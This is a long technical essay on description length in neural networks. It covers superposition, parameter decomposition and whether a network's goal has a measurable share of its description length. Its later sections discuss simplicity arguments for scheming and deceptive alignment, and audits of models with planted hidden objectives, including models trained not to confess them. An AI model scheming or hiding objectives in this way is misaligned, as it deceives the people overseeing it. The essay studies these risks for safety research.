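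Moderate random mixing also lowered the loss. The trained neurons worked mostly in the 50 directions that $M$ affects most, but Bhagat and colleagues could not fully explain how the network uses the mixing. A solution they built from $M$ by hand had a loss below 0.0833, but not as low as the trained network's. Shi and colleagues note that the loss curves come from single runs without error bars. Still, the experiment with $M$ set to zero is hard to reconcile with the original interpretation.

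Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then found a version that does seem to work by removing the mixing and training the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. Heimersheim was an author of all three papers. Suppose a network can either compute one function perfectly and ignore another, with errors of 0 and 1, or share its neurons between them, with an error of 0.75 on each. The squared errors add up to 1 for ignoring a function and 1.125 for sharing, which favours ignoring one. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.63, which favours sharing.

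With squared error, their network again computed half the functions and ignored the rest. With every higher power they tried, from 2.5 to 8, it computed all 100 about equally well. Each function used five to seven neurons, which they call its codeword, and each neuron served 10 to 12 functions. When they moved one function's activations onto another function's codeword of the same size, the output always switched to that other function.

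This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, at least in a network with one layer of neurons. But the outputs are only about 81 percent as strong as they should be. A single-layer network also avoids the hardest part of the problem, because the largest errors in Linsefors and colleagues' analysis first appear in the second layer.

The dispute partly weakens APD's evidence. APD did find separate components for functions that used overlapping sets of neurons, and that result is about the weights, whatever explains the network's loss. But it no longer shows that APD can separate functions computed in superposition. The expected answer, one component per function, also leaves out compensation for the mixing. SPD's results on the same network have the same weakness. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to test both methods on their network.

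Language models offer little direct evidence either way. In the one that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, every layer had fewer live subcomponents than its matrices have dimensions.

### Superposition saves neurons, not bits

A network's weights determine which circuits it implements, so the number of weights limits the number of circuits. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved this by counting in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. If one architecture can compute any function in some family by changing only its weights, then each function needs a different setting of the weights. Fewer than $2^b$ settings can be written in less than $b$ bits, so almost every function in a family of size $F$ needs at least about $\log_2 F$ bits.

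Their main example is a list of $m'$ ANDs, each of two out of $m$ inputs. With 100 inputs there are 4,950 pairs, and a list of 1,000 different pairs takes about 12,100 bits, or 12 bits per AND. In general, they prove that the number of bits needed to describe the network's parameters must grow at least in proportion to $m'\log m'$, even if the network is allowed to be wrong on a fixed share of inputs below one half. The abstract states this bound as a number of parameters instead of bits. If each weight takes a constant number of bits and the matrices are square, the network needs at least on the order of $\sqrt{m'\log m'}$ neurons.

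The proof holds with or without superposition. Superposition can greatly reduce the number of neurons, but 1,000 pairs chosen at random take about 12 bits each to specify whether or not their ANDs share neurons. Overlapping mechanisms can therefore still take bits to specify.

However, these bits measure the choice of functions, not the amount of computation. If the order of the outputs doesn't matter, the 1,000 pairs take only about 3,600 bits. If the network computes all 4,950 ANDs in any order, counting gives a lower bound of zero because there is nothing left to choose. Hänni and colleagues prove that in a wide enough network with random weights, one can already read off the AND of every pair. Such a network computes a great deal, but its description needs only a random seed. Bits are needed when later layers have to pick out particular pairs.

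Adler and Shavit's bound also holds only for almost all lists, because a regular list can have a much shorter description. For example, "pair each input with the next" describes 99 ANDs in a few words.

In a footnote, Bushnaq and Mendel make the stronger claim that the large network's minimum description length can't be less than the sum of the small networks'. This is approximately true if the small networks are independent of one another, like pairs chosen at random. But if two circuits are identical, a sender can describe one and say that it occurs twice. In general, a joint description is at most about as long as the separate descriptions combined, and it may be much shorter.

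### Five features in 21 bits

The five-feature, two-dimensional network in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) shows that the weights of mechanisms can add up when their bits do not. Its matrix $W$ has two rows and five columns. Each column is one mechanism, and no two share an entry, so the weights divide perfectly. At 8 bits per number, each column takes 16 bits and all five take 80.

But if the columns point to the corners of a regular pentagon, the matrix has a much shorter description. The radius takes 8 bits, and the direction of the first feature's column takes another 8. The other four features can occupy the remaining corners in 24 different orders, so specifying the order takes 4.6 bits. The total is about 21 bits, plus a bit or so to specify that the matrix is a pentagon. A trained pentagon would be slightly irregular, but this method would still save bits. If every number were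 off by up to four rounding steps, correcting all ten would take about 32 bits, for a total of about 52.

The separate lengths therefore exceed the joint length by almost 60 bits in the regular case, and there is no single way to divide the 21 bits. If the sender describes the columns one at a time, the first takes 16 bits. The second takes 2 bits, because four corners are free, the next two take 1.6 bits and 1 bit, and the last takes none. Any feature could come first or last, so its column takes 16 bits on its own and 0 bits if the receiver already has the other four. Averaging over all orders gives each column 4.1 bits, which is fair but still a convention.

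Comparing two whole networks gives another answer. Suppose the features in a four-feature network would form a square. By the same method, describing that network takes about 18.6 bits, so the fifth feature adds 2 bits. But adding it would also move the four original columns, so those 2 bits are not the description length of any part of the five-feature network.

Some of the 21 bits don't affect the output. The network multiplies by $W$ and then by its transpose, so the result depends only on the lengths of the columns and the angles between them. Rotating or reflecting the whole pentagon changes neither. Apart from the offsets, describing what the network does takes only the radius and one of 12 orders, or 11.6 bits. The other 9 bits would matter only if another part of the network used the two activations in the middle.

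### Locations and error correction

The pentagon is regular because equal spacing spreads the interference evenly. A feature can take any corner that no other feature occupies. Larger networks also use bits for arrangements like this, and it is hard to say which mechanism's description length should include them.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network has 10,000 weights, which take 80,000 bits at 8 bits each. They could replace these with the codewords and three numbers: one weight for the neurons in a function's codeword, one for all other neurons, and a scale for the output. The output weights then follow from the input weights by a standard formula. This version's loss was 13 percent higher than the trained network's. Computing half the functions perfectly and ignoring the rest would make the loss 28 times as high.

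Choosing five neurons out of 50 takes 21 bits, so 100 codewords take about 2,100. But it hardly matters which neurons each function gets. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also generated codewords at random, with five neurons for each function and ten functions for each neuron, and then swapped connections to reduce the overlaps. The resulting network's loss was only 12 percent above the trained network's. A receiver could repeat this procedure from a random seed, so all 100 locations together take little more than the seed and a short program, even though describing one location alone takes 21 bits. Without the swaps, the loss was 67 percent above the trained network's, so reducing the overlaps helps, but low overlap is a property of the whole set of codewords rather than of any one codeword.

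Specifying where a mechanism sits in the network can account for nearly all of its apparent length. In the earlier example with 10,000 circuits, each circuit has 100 weights per layer, which take 800 bits. Its term in the large matrix has rank at most ten, and a matrix of that size and rank has about 200,000 free numbers, which take 1.6 million bits. Almost all of the difference specifies the circuit's location in the large network. A receiver who knew the rule for placing circuits could work that out. The dictionary lengths in the last section are for subcomponents described in place, so they may include much of this kind of information. It is unknown whether a trained network follows any placement rule short enough to remove it.

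The bits that describe error correction are harder to assign to individual mechanisms. In Hänni and colleagues' deep design, every second layer only removes noise, and its weights would be unnecessary if there were just a few circuits. One could divide the bits for these weights among the circuits or list them separately as shared. Listing them as shared seems more honest, but then the description lengths of the individual mechanisms no longer add up to that of the network.

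### Unused circuits that push the same way

Interference also limits how strictly one can test whether a mechanism is unused. In these designs, the disturbances from unused circuits mostly cancel, but an adversary can undo the cancellation, as in the earlier example of 100 unused subcomponents.

This can make even a correct decomposition fail. Suppose an output should be 1, and 10,000 unused circuits each shift it by 0.001, up or down at random. In the intact network the error is typically about 0.1, but an adversary that removes every circuit pushing downward raises the error to about 5.

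Requiring complete robustness would also inflate the count of mechanisms in use. Keeping the worst error down to 0.1 would allow only about 200 of the 10,000 mechanisms to count as unused, with roughly 100 pushing the error in each direction. The other 9,800 would have to count as in use on an input unrelated to them, so the description length per input would mostly measure noise.

The shared masks in Bushnaq and colleagues' evaluation avoid much of this problem. Suppose each circuit in the example pushes the output upward on some texts and downward on others. An adversary that had to push the output upward on 128 texts at once could then shift it by only about 0.35 on average. This test is much fairer to a correct decomposition, though it still allows more error than the intact network has. Whether a mechanism counts as unused therefore depends on which removals one allows and how much error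 one tolerates.

Not every design has this problem. According to a comment on *Ping pong computation in superposition*, the design it describes has no noise, but in the version described in the last section only one circuit can be active at a time.

### What is left of the objection

A mechanism can have its own description length even if it shares all its weights with other mechanisms. Overlapping mechanisms can still be separate vectors with a definite sum, and if they are independent, their description lengths also add up. But if mechanisms share information, their individual lengths don't add up to the total, however the weights are decomposed.

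Superposition is only one source of this difficulty. Two mechanisms with separate neurons would share bits just as much if one were a copy of the other. Superposition makes sharing more likely because mechanisms must fit around one another. However, Linsefors and colleagues' calculation assumes that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated. They warn that similar circuits can reuse machinery, but that their errors may then add up instead of cancelling. The calculation showing low interference is therefore simplest when the mechanisms' bits are most likely to add.

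In general, one can assign a mechanism only a range of description lengths. The upper end is the number of bits needed to describe it to a receiver who has nothing else, and the lower end is the number needed if the receiver already has the rest of the network. For a column of the pentagon, the range is 0 to 16 bits, which is too wide to be of much use. For one of the width-ten circuits, with weights unrelated to those of the others and a known rule for its location, both ends are close to 800 bits per layer. None of these papers measures the range for a mechanism in a trained language model.

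## What a goal's share of description length could mean

Some researchers argue that training favours networks with simple goals, and that the simplest goals are rarely the intended ones. But shared information allows a range of description lengths for a goal, so how much simpler one goal is than another depends on where in that range one measures.

### Why training might favour short goals

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes networks that search through possible plans for ones that score well on an objective stored inside the network. Training selects these networks by their behaviour, so training can't distinguish between objectives that lead to the same behaviour. In the paper's example, a network is trained to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. A network that seeks doors and one that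 seeks red things would do equally well until a maze had a blue door.

More unintended objectives than intended ones usually fit the training data, so there are more chances that one of them has a short description. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect that, in most cases, several networks with unintended objectives will be simpler than any network with the intended one. They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes. To care about that directly, humans would have needed an innate model of DNA, because their senses gave them no way to infer that it existed. Goals about food and pain take much less to specify, since humans can already sense both.

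They also suggest using an objective's length in bits to measure how hard it is to reach through training. About $2^n$ binary descriptions are shorter than $n$ bits, so each extra bit in the intended objective doubles the number of shorter alternatives that the training data has to rule out. One well-chosen example, such as a blue door, can rule out many of them.

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) divides a network of this kind into a world model, a search procedure and an objective. Networks that do equally well on demanding tasks need much the same world model and search procedure, so their description lengths differ mainly because of the objective. Hubinger compares three kinds of network, all with world models that fully represent what training rewards.

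| What the network pursues | What its objective has to specify |
|---|---|
| The rewarded objective, written into the network | The whole of that objective |
| Whatever its designers turn out to want | The simplest pointer that always picks out the right thing |
| Some other long-term goal, with good behaviour in training as a means to it | The simplest long-term goal of any kind |

A more complicated training objective lengthens the first two descriptions but not the third, so the third kind of network is the simplest if the objective is complicated enough. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls such a network a schemer if it performs well in training in order to gain power later. A schemer needs extra reasoning to work out that good behaviour serves its goal, so a preference for fast computation would disfavour schemers. Hubinger doubts that such a preference will help much, because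 the smallest networks that fit their training data tend to generalise worst.

### Before and after the capabilities

In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, a section of the same report, Carlsmith estimated how many parameters a simple goal could save. Suppose a network with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 percent of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters on average. A one-parameter goal would save 999,999 parameters, about a millionth of the network, compared with a goal that spelled out honesty in full.

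Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer also has to understand honesty, if only to imitate it. The relevant quantity is therefore the description length the goal adds to a network that already has the concept of honesty.

Let $C$ stand for a network's capabilities and $G$ for its goal. $L(C)$ and $L(G)$ are their lengths when the receiver has nothing else, $L(C,G)$ is the length of a joint description, and $L(G \mid C)$ is the length of the goal for a receiver who already has the capabilities. The chain rule for description length relates them:

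$$L(C,G) = L(C) + L(G \mid C) = L(G) + L(C \mid G).$$

The sender can describe either the capabilities or the goal first, and the total length is the same. Describing the capabilities first has the form of the two-part code, with the capabilities in place of the model. Suppose the capabilities alone take 10,000 bits, the goal alone takes 1,000, and both together take 10,300.

| Order of description | Bits for the goal | Bits for the capabilities | Goal's share |
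|---|---|---|---|
| Goal first | 1,000 | 9,300 | 9.7% |
| Capabilities first | 300 | 10,000 | 2.9% |
| Average of the two | 650 | 9,650 | 6.3% |

The separate lengths add up to 11,000 bits, so the goal and the capabilities share 700 bits. Whichever is described first has to include those 700 bits, as with the features for a bird and an animal. If they shared nothing, the goal would take 1,000 bits whether it was described first or second.

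The table gives three candidates for the goal's length: its length alone, its length given the capabilities, and the average over both orders. The average is a Shapley value, which economists use to divide a joint cost among the people who cause it. Its advantage is that the parts' lengths add up to the total, but it depends on how one divides up the network. Suppose one lists the world model and the search procedure separately, and each contains the same 700 bits that the goal needs. The goal then comes before both in only a third of the orders, so its average falls to 533 bits, or 5.2 percent, even though the network and the code are unchanged.

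### Goals as pointers

A goal can take many bits to describe on its own but few once the capabilities have been described, if it refers to something the network already represents. "Do what the user wants" is a short instruction only for someone who knows what users are and how to tell what they want. In the worked example, the 700 shared bits might describe that concept, and the other 300 might connect it to the search procedure. A sender who described the goal first would have to include the concept in the goal's description.

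If a goal is stored as a pointer to a concept the network already represents, the goal doesn't have to be complicated just because the concept is. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese aesthetic ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. *Wabi-sabi* probably takes more parameters to represent, but once a network has both concepts, it isn't clear why pursuing one should take more parameters than pursuing the other.

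One possible reason is that the network stores its concepts in something like a numbered database, with simpler concepts nearer the front. If pleasure is number 15 and *wabi-sabi* is number 125,355, their positions take about 4 and 17 bits to write. Carlsmith doubts that real networks work this way, but uses the idea to state what may be the best version of the simplicity argument. Many different goals could motivate scheming, so one of them may well be among the first 100 entries. If the intended goal is at position 12,634, pointing to that earlier entry instead would save at least 7 bits.

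On this picture, the savings are tiny compared with the size of the network. Even if there are $2^{50}$ concepts to choose from, a pointer to one of them needs at most 50 bits on average. If each bit takes one parameter, 50 bits take up one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter network.

A pointer that picks out the right thing may take more bits than this suggests. Hubinger gives the example of a duckling that treats the first thing it sees as its mother. The rule is short, but it fails if a human hatched the egg. "What the user wants" has a similar problem, because it could refer to the words the user typed, the person at the keyboard or the head of the company. If a network already distinguishes these, it can point to the right one with few bits. Otherwise the goal has to include the distinction.

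The concept may also be absent from the weights. Hubinger argues that a network can infer what training rewards while it runs, so the result exists only in its activations. One would then have to measure the goal's length given the network's inputs as well as its capabilities. Hubinger and colleagues noted in 2019 that inferring the objective from inputs gives networks that point to the training objective, and those that only imitate it, an advantage over networks that have the whole objective written into their weights. This doesn't explain why training would favor imitation over pointing.

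### How much a few bits matter

Hubinger's comparison depends on the difference in description length between two goals, given the same capabilities, and not on the goal's share of the network. If each additional bit halves the chance that training selects a network, a saving of 10 bits makes the simpler network 1,024 times as likely, whatever the total length. Hubinger does not know how large the difference is. If schemers are simpler by 10 bits, a modest change to training might compensate, but if they are simpler by 10,000, developers might have to redesign training fundamentally.

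By the same rule, the 50 bits that Carlsmith considers negligible would change the odds by a factor of about $10^{15}$, and the 7 bits from the database would change them by a factor of 128. Carlsmith does not assume this rule. The argument for simplicity that Carlsmith finds most compelling is that a simpler algorithm leaves more parameters free for other uses, which improves performance. For that argument, the right measure is the goal's length given the capabilities, as a share of the network's capacity. Freeing 50 parameters out of a trillion would hardly improve performance.

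Much of this disagreement is therefore about how each extra bit in a goal's description affects the chance that training produces that goal, and measuring description length more accurately would not settle it. Hubinger and Carlsmith both cite work by Mingard and colleagues, who found that gradient descent reaches particular solutions about as often as randomly sampling weights that fit the data would, and that random weights favour simple functions. These findings support some bias towards simplicity in training. But Carlsmith describes one of the experiments as using a small network with a single yes-or-no output, which is far from showing that each extra bit halves a goal's probability.

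If training strongly favoured simplicity and "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, training would tend to produce that goal even in a network trained entirely on collecting gold coins. Carlsmith finds this implausible. Concepts that matter during training may be easier to turn into goals, but that would make the intended goal more likely too.

A goal's standalone description length matters if a network learns the goal before the concepts it involves, or encodes those concepts again instead of reusing them. Hubinger thinks that for complex tasks, most of the world model is likely to come first. None of these arguments depends on the Shapley average, which divides up the total description length but doesn't predict which goal training will select.

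Some arguments about scheming depend on how many possible goals would lead to it, which even a perfect measurement of one goal's length would not reveal. Suppose a network's goal occupies ten bits, and that 512 of the 1,024 possible settings lead to scheming while only one gives the intended goal. Training has to fix one bit to get a schemer and all ten to get the intended goal. But each setting takes ten bits to write down, so the trained network's goal would have the same length in either case. Carlsmith warns against confusing the simplicity of a whole set of goals with the simplicity of any one goal in it.

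Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject such counting arguments. They point out that far more functions memorise the training data than generalise from it, yet trained networks usually generalise. One network learned four-digit addition from 992 examples and did well on new problems, although almost every function that fits the examples would get the new problems wrong. They parody arguments from simplicity in the same way, by pointing out that a network could memorise the examples and give the same answer to every other problem, which is simpler than adding.

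This objection is strong against counting all functions equally, but weaker against description length. The memorising network would have to store 992 answers at about 14 bits each, or roughly 14,000 bits, whereas a short program can add any two numbers. A schemer doesn't need to store such a list, because it uses its other capabilities to work out how to behave.

More recent work puts less weight on length alone. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes reward-seeking, an alternative to scheming, as a plausible outcome because it is a simple goal that requires no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. A comment on *Physics of RL* suggests a factor other than length. Varied training may favour motivations that apply in many environments, if what the network learns in one carries over to others. Some motivations may also spread because they help a network improve its rewards faster.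 If effects like these are large, a goal's description length would be a poor guide to whether training produces it.

### Whether a network has a goal slot

The worked example assumes that we can identify which part of a network is its goal. In *The goal-guarding hypothesis*, another section of the report, Carlsmith describes a network with a "goal slot" and a "goal-achieving engine". Changing the contents of the slot would direct the same abilities towards something else. Carlsmith contrasts this clean goal-directedness with a messy kind, in which the goal may be a tangle of habits, impulses and patterns of attention that is hard to separate from the network's capabilities.

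The best reason to expect a slot for the goal is that it can shorten the whole description. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a long maze. Listing every turn takes many bits, but a general method for finding a path is short and works for any maze. A network with such a method needs only a destination, which is a separate and replaceable goal.

Belrose and Pope reply that this flexibility is inefficient. A fully general engine has to keep information useful only for goals the network does not have, and it can't take shortcuts suited to the network's actual goal. They note that training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from separately trained parts. On their view, a network learns many context-dependent habits, and people attribute a goal to it afterwards to summarise its behaviour.

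They also argue that an explicit objective need not be the system's goal. In a hospital system, for example, a language model might propose many plans for an operation and a classifier might pick the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. The classifier is easy to identify, and one could measure its length. But with enough plans to choose from, the system might pick one that has the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, because the classifier rates that plan as very unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. The goal the system pursues in practice depends on both the language model and the classifier, so the length of the classifier, which is only one component, is the length of a goal only in favourable cases.

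Even if a network has no separate slot for its goal and its mechanisms are tangled together, one could still compare the shortest descriptions of two whole networks that have the same abilities but different goals. The difference in length would be meaningful as long as one could decide which differences in behaviour come from goals and which from abilities. It would also include everything a goal requires, not just the representation of the goal itself. Carlsmith points out that a schemer's reasoning about when to cooperate and when to defect may need parameters of its own, which could offset some of the length saved by having a simpler goal.

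Belrose and Pope's case also depends less on the slot than it may seem. Belrose later explained that they attacked the idea only to block one way of rescuing the counting argument. In their view, that argument already fails unless there is a reason to treat all goals as equally likely. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) needs no slot. It traces how the actions a pattern of cognition produces affect that pattern's influence once the system is in use. Such a pattern can be a long-term goal or a habit of reaching for any trash in view.

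### The choice of language

Hubinger measures an algorithm's simplicity by the length of the code needed to write it down. The ideal form of this measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output on a chosen universal computer. No procedure can compute it for every output, because there is no general way to tell whether a shorter candidate program will ever finish running.

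In practice, one can find short programs but usually can't show that they are the shortest. This is a serious problem for estimating the goal's length given the capabilities, which is a small difference between two large numbers. If the best known descriptions take 10,300 and 10,000 bits, the difference is 300 bits, and shortening just one description by 3 percent would change it by about that much. The matrices that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed take 226 million bits at 8 bits per number, and shortening that description by only one part in 750,000 would also change the difference by about 300 bits.

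The chain rule is also only approximate for Kolmogorov complexity. Its error can grow with the logarithm of the total length. For 10,300 bits that logarithm is about 13, which is more than the 7 bits saved in the database example.

The result depends on the programming language as well. For any two universal languages $A$ and $B$, there is a constant $c$ such that

$$|K_A(x) - K_B(x)| \le c$$

for every output $x$, because a program in one language can run in the other with the help of a fixed translator. For very long outputs the constant hardly matters, but a goal may be shorter than the translator. Suppose one goal takes 40 bits in language $A$ and another takes 60. If $c$ is only 30, the first could take 70 bits in language $B$ and the second 30, which reverses their order. Carlsmith is unsure when such constants matter to the argument about schemers.

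Measuring both goals given the same capabilities makes the comparison depend less on the choice of language, because the network's own concepts then supply much of that language. The pointers still need a code, though, and numbering the database differently would give different goals the shorter descriptions. Belrose and Pope add that if the code is chosen to give likely hypotheses short descriptions, "simple" just means "likely". An intuition that some goal is simple would then be no evidence that training will produce it.

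Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters that a network uses for an algorithm. This count doesn't require a description language from outside the network, and parameters are a resource that training has to allocate. But it doesn't settle how to count parameters that serve several purposes at once, and the same algorithm might need more parameters in one architecture than in another.

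## Whether decomposed weights could reveal a goal's share

To measure a goal's share in a real network, one would decompose a network that pursues something, find the components whose removal changes what it pursues but not what it can do, check them under adversarial masks, group them, and count the bits in the group. Nobody appears to have done this. Published parameter decompositions cover toy networks and language models, but apparently no agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) and no model with a known hidden objective. One could also decompose only the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights, but Bushnaq and colleagues and *Weights Read and Write Features* both leave this for future work.

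### From a decomposition to a number of bits

Size need not prevent researchers from decomposing an agent's weights. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a language model with 67 million weights, and a well-studied maze-solving agent has only 3.5 million. But VPD compares outputs one position at a time, whereas an agent's errors build up over an episode. If the masked network picks a different move 1 percent of the time, it will depart from the original at least once in about 26 percent of 30-move episodes. Researchers would have to compare whole episodes as well as single moves.

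Choosing a method is harder for larger networks. *Weights Read and Write Features* tested its method on one matrix in each of three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. On a matrix from Gemma-2-2b, the new method's components scored 62 percent on the odd-one-out test of interpretability, while VPD's scored 20 percent, no better than guessing. However, the new method drops VPD's requirements that the components sum to the weights and that the unused ones can be removed in any combination, because these had mixed or harmful effects in the paper's experiments. A component that represents a goal would need to be interpretable and also meet these requirements.

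The second step needs a way to tell a lost goal from a lost skill, because an agent that wanders at random after a component is removed may have lost either. A component can also be indispensable without having anything to do with the network's goal. Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent in the last attention layer whose removal essentially destroyed the model's ability to predict a closing bracket, while removing the layer's other selected output subcomponents lowered the bracket's probability only from 0.547 to 0.498. They think this subcomponent mainly sets the typical size of the activations.

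Replacing a goal would be more informative than removing it. The nearest example is in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026), which looked only for the mechanisms behind two lines of Python code. Its language model, with 85 million weights outside the token tables, completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Vigouroux and Sharkey found 248 subcomponents in use on these prompts, chose two pairs that were specific to one prompt or the other, and swapped the column vectors within each pair. The edited model completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", and its predictions on most other text hardly changed. It could still recognise both libraries and write both abbreviations, but it matched them the other way round. Swapping a goal should have the same kind of effect, though a memorised abbreviation is much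 simpler to swap.

In the third step, adversarial masks would have to test the replacement as well as the original. No removal of supposedly unused parts should change which target the agent picks while the old goal component is in place, or bring the old goal back after a new one replaces it. VPD's search looks for any large error in the output, so it would need a new objective to test this. The result would also depend on how thorough the search was, just as predicting one pronoun took six subcomponents under a lenient test and 150 under a strict one. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring robustness to the removals that someone might actually make, which here would include replacing the goal.

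If a goal were active at every position, the published grouping formula would merge it with any other mechanism that is always active, such as the one that attends to recent tokens. The group's description length would then include both, so it would not show how much belonged to the goal.

The last step requires choosing among the three meanings of a goal's share. Existing methods count the numbers in a component as if the receiver had no other information. None calculates the goal's length given the capabilities, the quantity that matters most to the arguments about scheming.

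### A goal in constant use

If a network pursues the same goal on every input, parameter decomposition has no inputs without the goal to use for comparison. VPD can find a mechanism that the network uses on nearly every input, but it would have trouble separating a goal from a skill in the same matrix if the network uses both on every input.

One could create the missing contrast by training an agent that sometimes follows its own goal and sometimes follows an instruction. Vigouroux and Sharkey show how comparing sets of inputs can sort subcomponents. They decomposed the four-layer model studied by Bushnaq and colleagues on numpy and pandas prompts, first separately and then together. Of the 77 subcomponents in the joint decomposition, 18 matched only the numpy run, 19 matched only the pandas run, 32 matched both, and eight had no strong match. In the agent, the candidates for the goal would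 be the subcomponents that matter only when it follows its own goal.

This works only if the agent stops using its own goal when it receives an instruction. It might instead keep the goal active while the instruction overrides it, or its only lasting goal might be to follow instructions. In the second case, the contrast would reveal the agent's default choices but not the goal behind them.

### A goal in the links or in the prompt

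A goal may also lie in how components connect. In an attention head, leaving out the adjustment for distance, the score that determines how much one position attends to another is

$$\text{score}(x,y)=\sum_{c,c'}\big(V_c^\top x\big)\,\big(U_c^\top U_{c'}\big)\,\big(V_{c'}^\top y\big),$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the activations at the two positions, $c$ runs over the query subcomponents and $c'$ over the key subcomponents. The middle factor measures how strongly a query and a key are linked. In the second layer of Bushnaq and colleagues' model, the 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents make 720 links in each head.

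Suppose an agent had a query that meant "find the target" and a key that meant "cheese". Removing the query would stop the agent from looking for anything, and removing the key would stop it from recognising cheese. Changing the goal while leaving the skills intact would require relinking the query to another key. The link is much like Carlsmith's pointer. If the agent already has 48 keys, choosing one takes 5.6 bits, whereas each of the two subcomponents would take 12,300 bits to write out in a matrix of this size. Adding up the components would therefore overstate the goal's length given the capabilities by a factor of several thousand.

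Language models can also take their goals from the prompt. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each copy of a 70-billion-parameter model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. Half of the models learned from examples of the behaviour, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model, PRISM-4, that behaves this way. During testing, the system prompt identifies each model as PRISM-4 but does not mention the behaviour.

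In the second group, the weights may contain a fact about PRISM-4 and a general ability to play whatever character the prompt names. A decomposition could find both without finding a goal component, because the goal would exist only once the model had read a prompt that connected them. Researchers would have to measure the goal's description length given the prompt, and say whether the fact about PRISM-4 belongs to the goal or to the capabilities.

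### Inputs on which rival goals agree

Components describe what a network does on the inputs used to find them, but two goals, such as seeking doors and seeking red things, may produce different behavior only on other inputs. A decomposition found without those inputs may not preserve the difference between the goals.

On a narrow set of inputs, the activations cover only some of the directions they can take on general text. The detectors have to be right in the directions covered but can be almost anything in the others. When Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed their language model on the numpy and pandas prompts alone, the subcomponents reproduced its answers to those prompts, but removing any of them badly damaged the model's performance on other text.

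To address this, they added general text. A full-rank remainder handles everything that the target prompts don't use, and it stays fully in place on the general text. On the target prompts, an adversary can remove some or all of the remainder, so that it cannot do the work of the subcomponents. With this method, they could erase the completion by removing the subcomponents specific to numpy or pandas, with almost no effect on other text.

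For a goal, the additional inputs would have to include cases where the rival goals lead to different behavior, such as cheese in the middle of the grid. Someone can construct these cases if they suspect a particular rival goal, but otherwise they would not know which cases to include.

Redundancy can hide part of a goal even with the right inputs. If two mechanisms can each steer the agent towards cheese, a decomposition may need only one of them to reproduce the agent's behaviour. Vigouroux and Sharkey consider this an unsolved problem and suspect it may be worse for their method, because the remainder can absorb the second mechanism. The bit count would then be too low, and replacing the mechanism the method found might not change what the agent pursues.

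### Evidence from a maze

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the activations of an agent whose goal was known to be ambiguous. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right five-by-five corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. They examined about 5,000 mazes at the square where the two routes part. Three distances, all involving the cheese, predicted the agent's choice with 82.4 percent accuracy, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing the cheese. The agent therefore seems to have two goals for different circumstances, and a description of its goals would have to include how it chooses between them.

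About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels (grids of activations that correspond to places in the maze) tracked the cheese's location. Mini and colleagues replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the deciding square in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. Setting a single activation to a high value often sent the agent to a chosen part of the maze.

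These results show that changing a small set of activations can redirect the agent without impairing its ability to get through a maze. But the channels may represent where the cheese is rather than the goal of reaching it. If someone moves the cheese on the agent's internal map, an agent that seeks cheese will go to the new location with its goal unchanged. Changing the goal would require making the agent ignore cheese it can see, or seek something else.

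The 11 channels are also only part of the mechanism. When Mini and colleagues edited one channel on 13-by-13 mazes, the average probability of the agent taking the path to a chosen square, scaled for path length, was 0.647. It was 0.695 when they edited all 11 and higher still when they moved the actual cheese, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a later study of an agent in the game Heist, similarly reports a strong but not absolute preference. The agent went for blue first about 93 percent of the time, and its encoding of the target was easy to redirect. Neither study decomposed the weights or counted bits.

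### Evidence from deliberate changes to a model

Models with planted objectives offer a different kind of evidence, because the experimenter knows what training added. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes an early case, in which Marks and colleagues trained a model with an exploitable reward and compared ways of discovering its hidden objective. Sheshadri and colleagues extended the idea to 56 models. They gave an investigating AI agent various tools and let it make ten guesses about each model's hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0 percent with the best tool, which sampled many different text continuations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit.

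The planted behaviours are separable in one sense, since subtracting the added weights would restore the original model. But this is only because the experimenters added them afterwards, so it is little evidence about goals that develop together with a network's skills. The size of the addition doesn't measure the behaviour, since Sheshadri and colleagues used rank-64 adapters for all 14 behaviours, then added a second adapter to train the model not to confess. Even if a rank-one adapter were enough to change a model's broad behaviour, its description length would measure a change to a model that already had the relevant concepts, not a goal.

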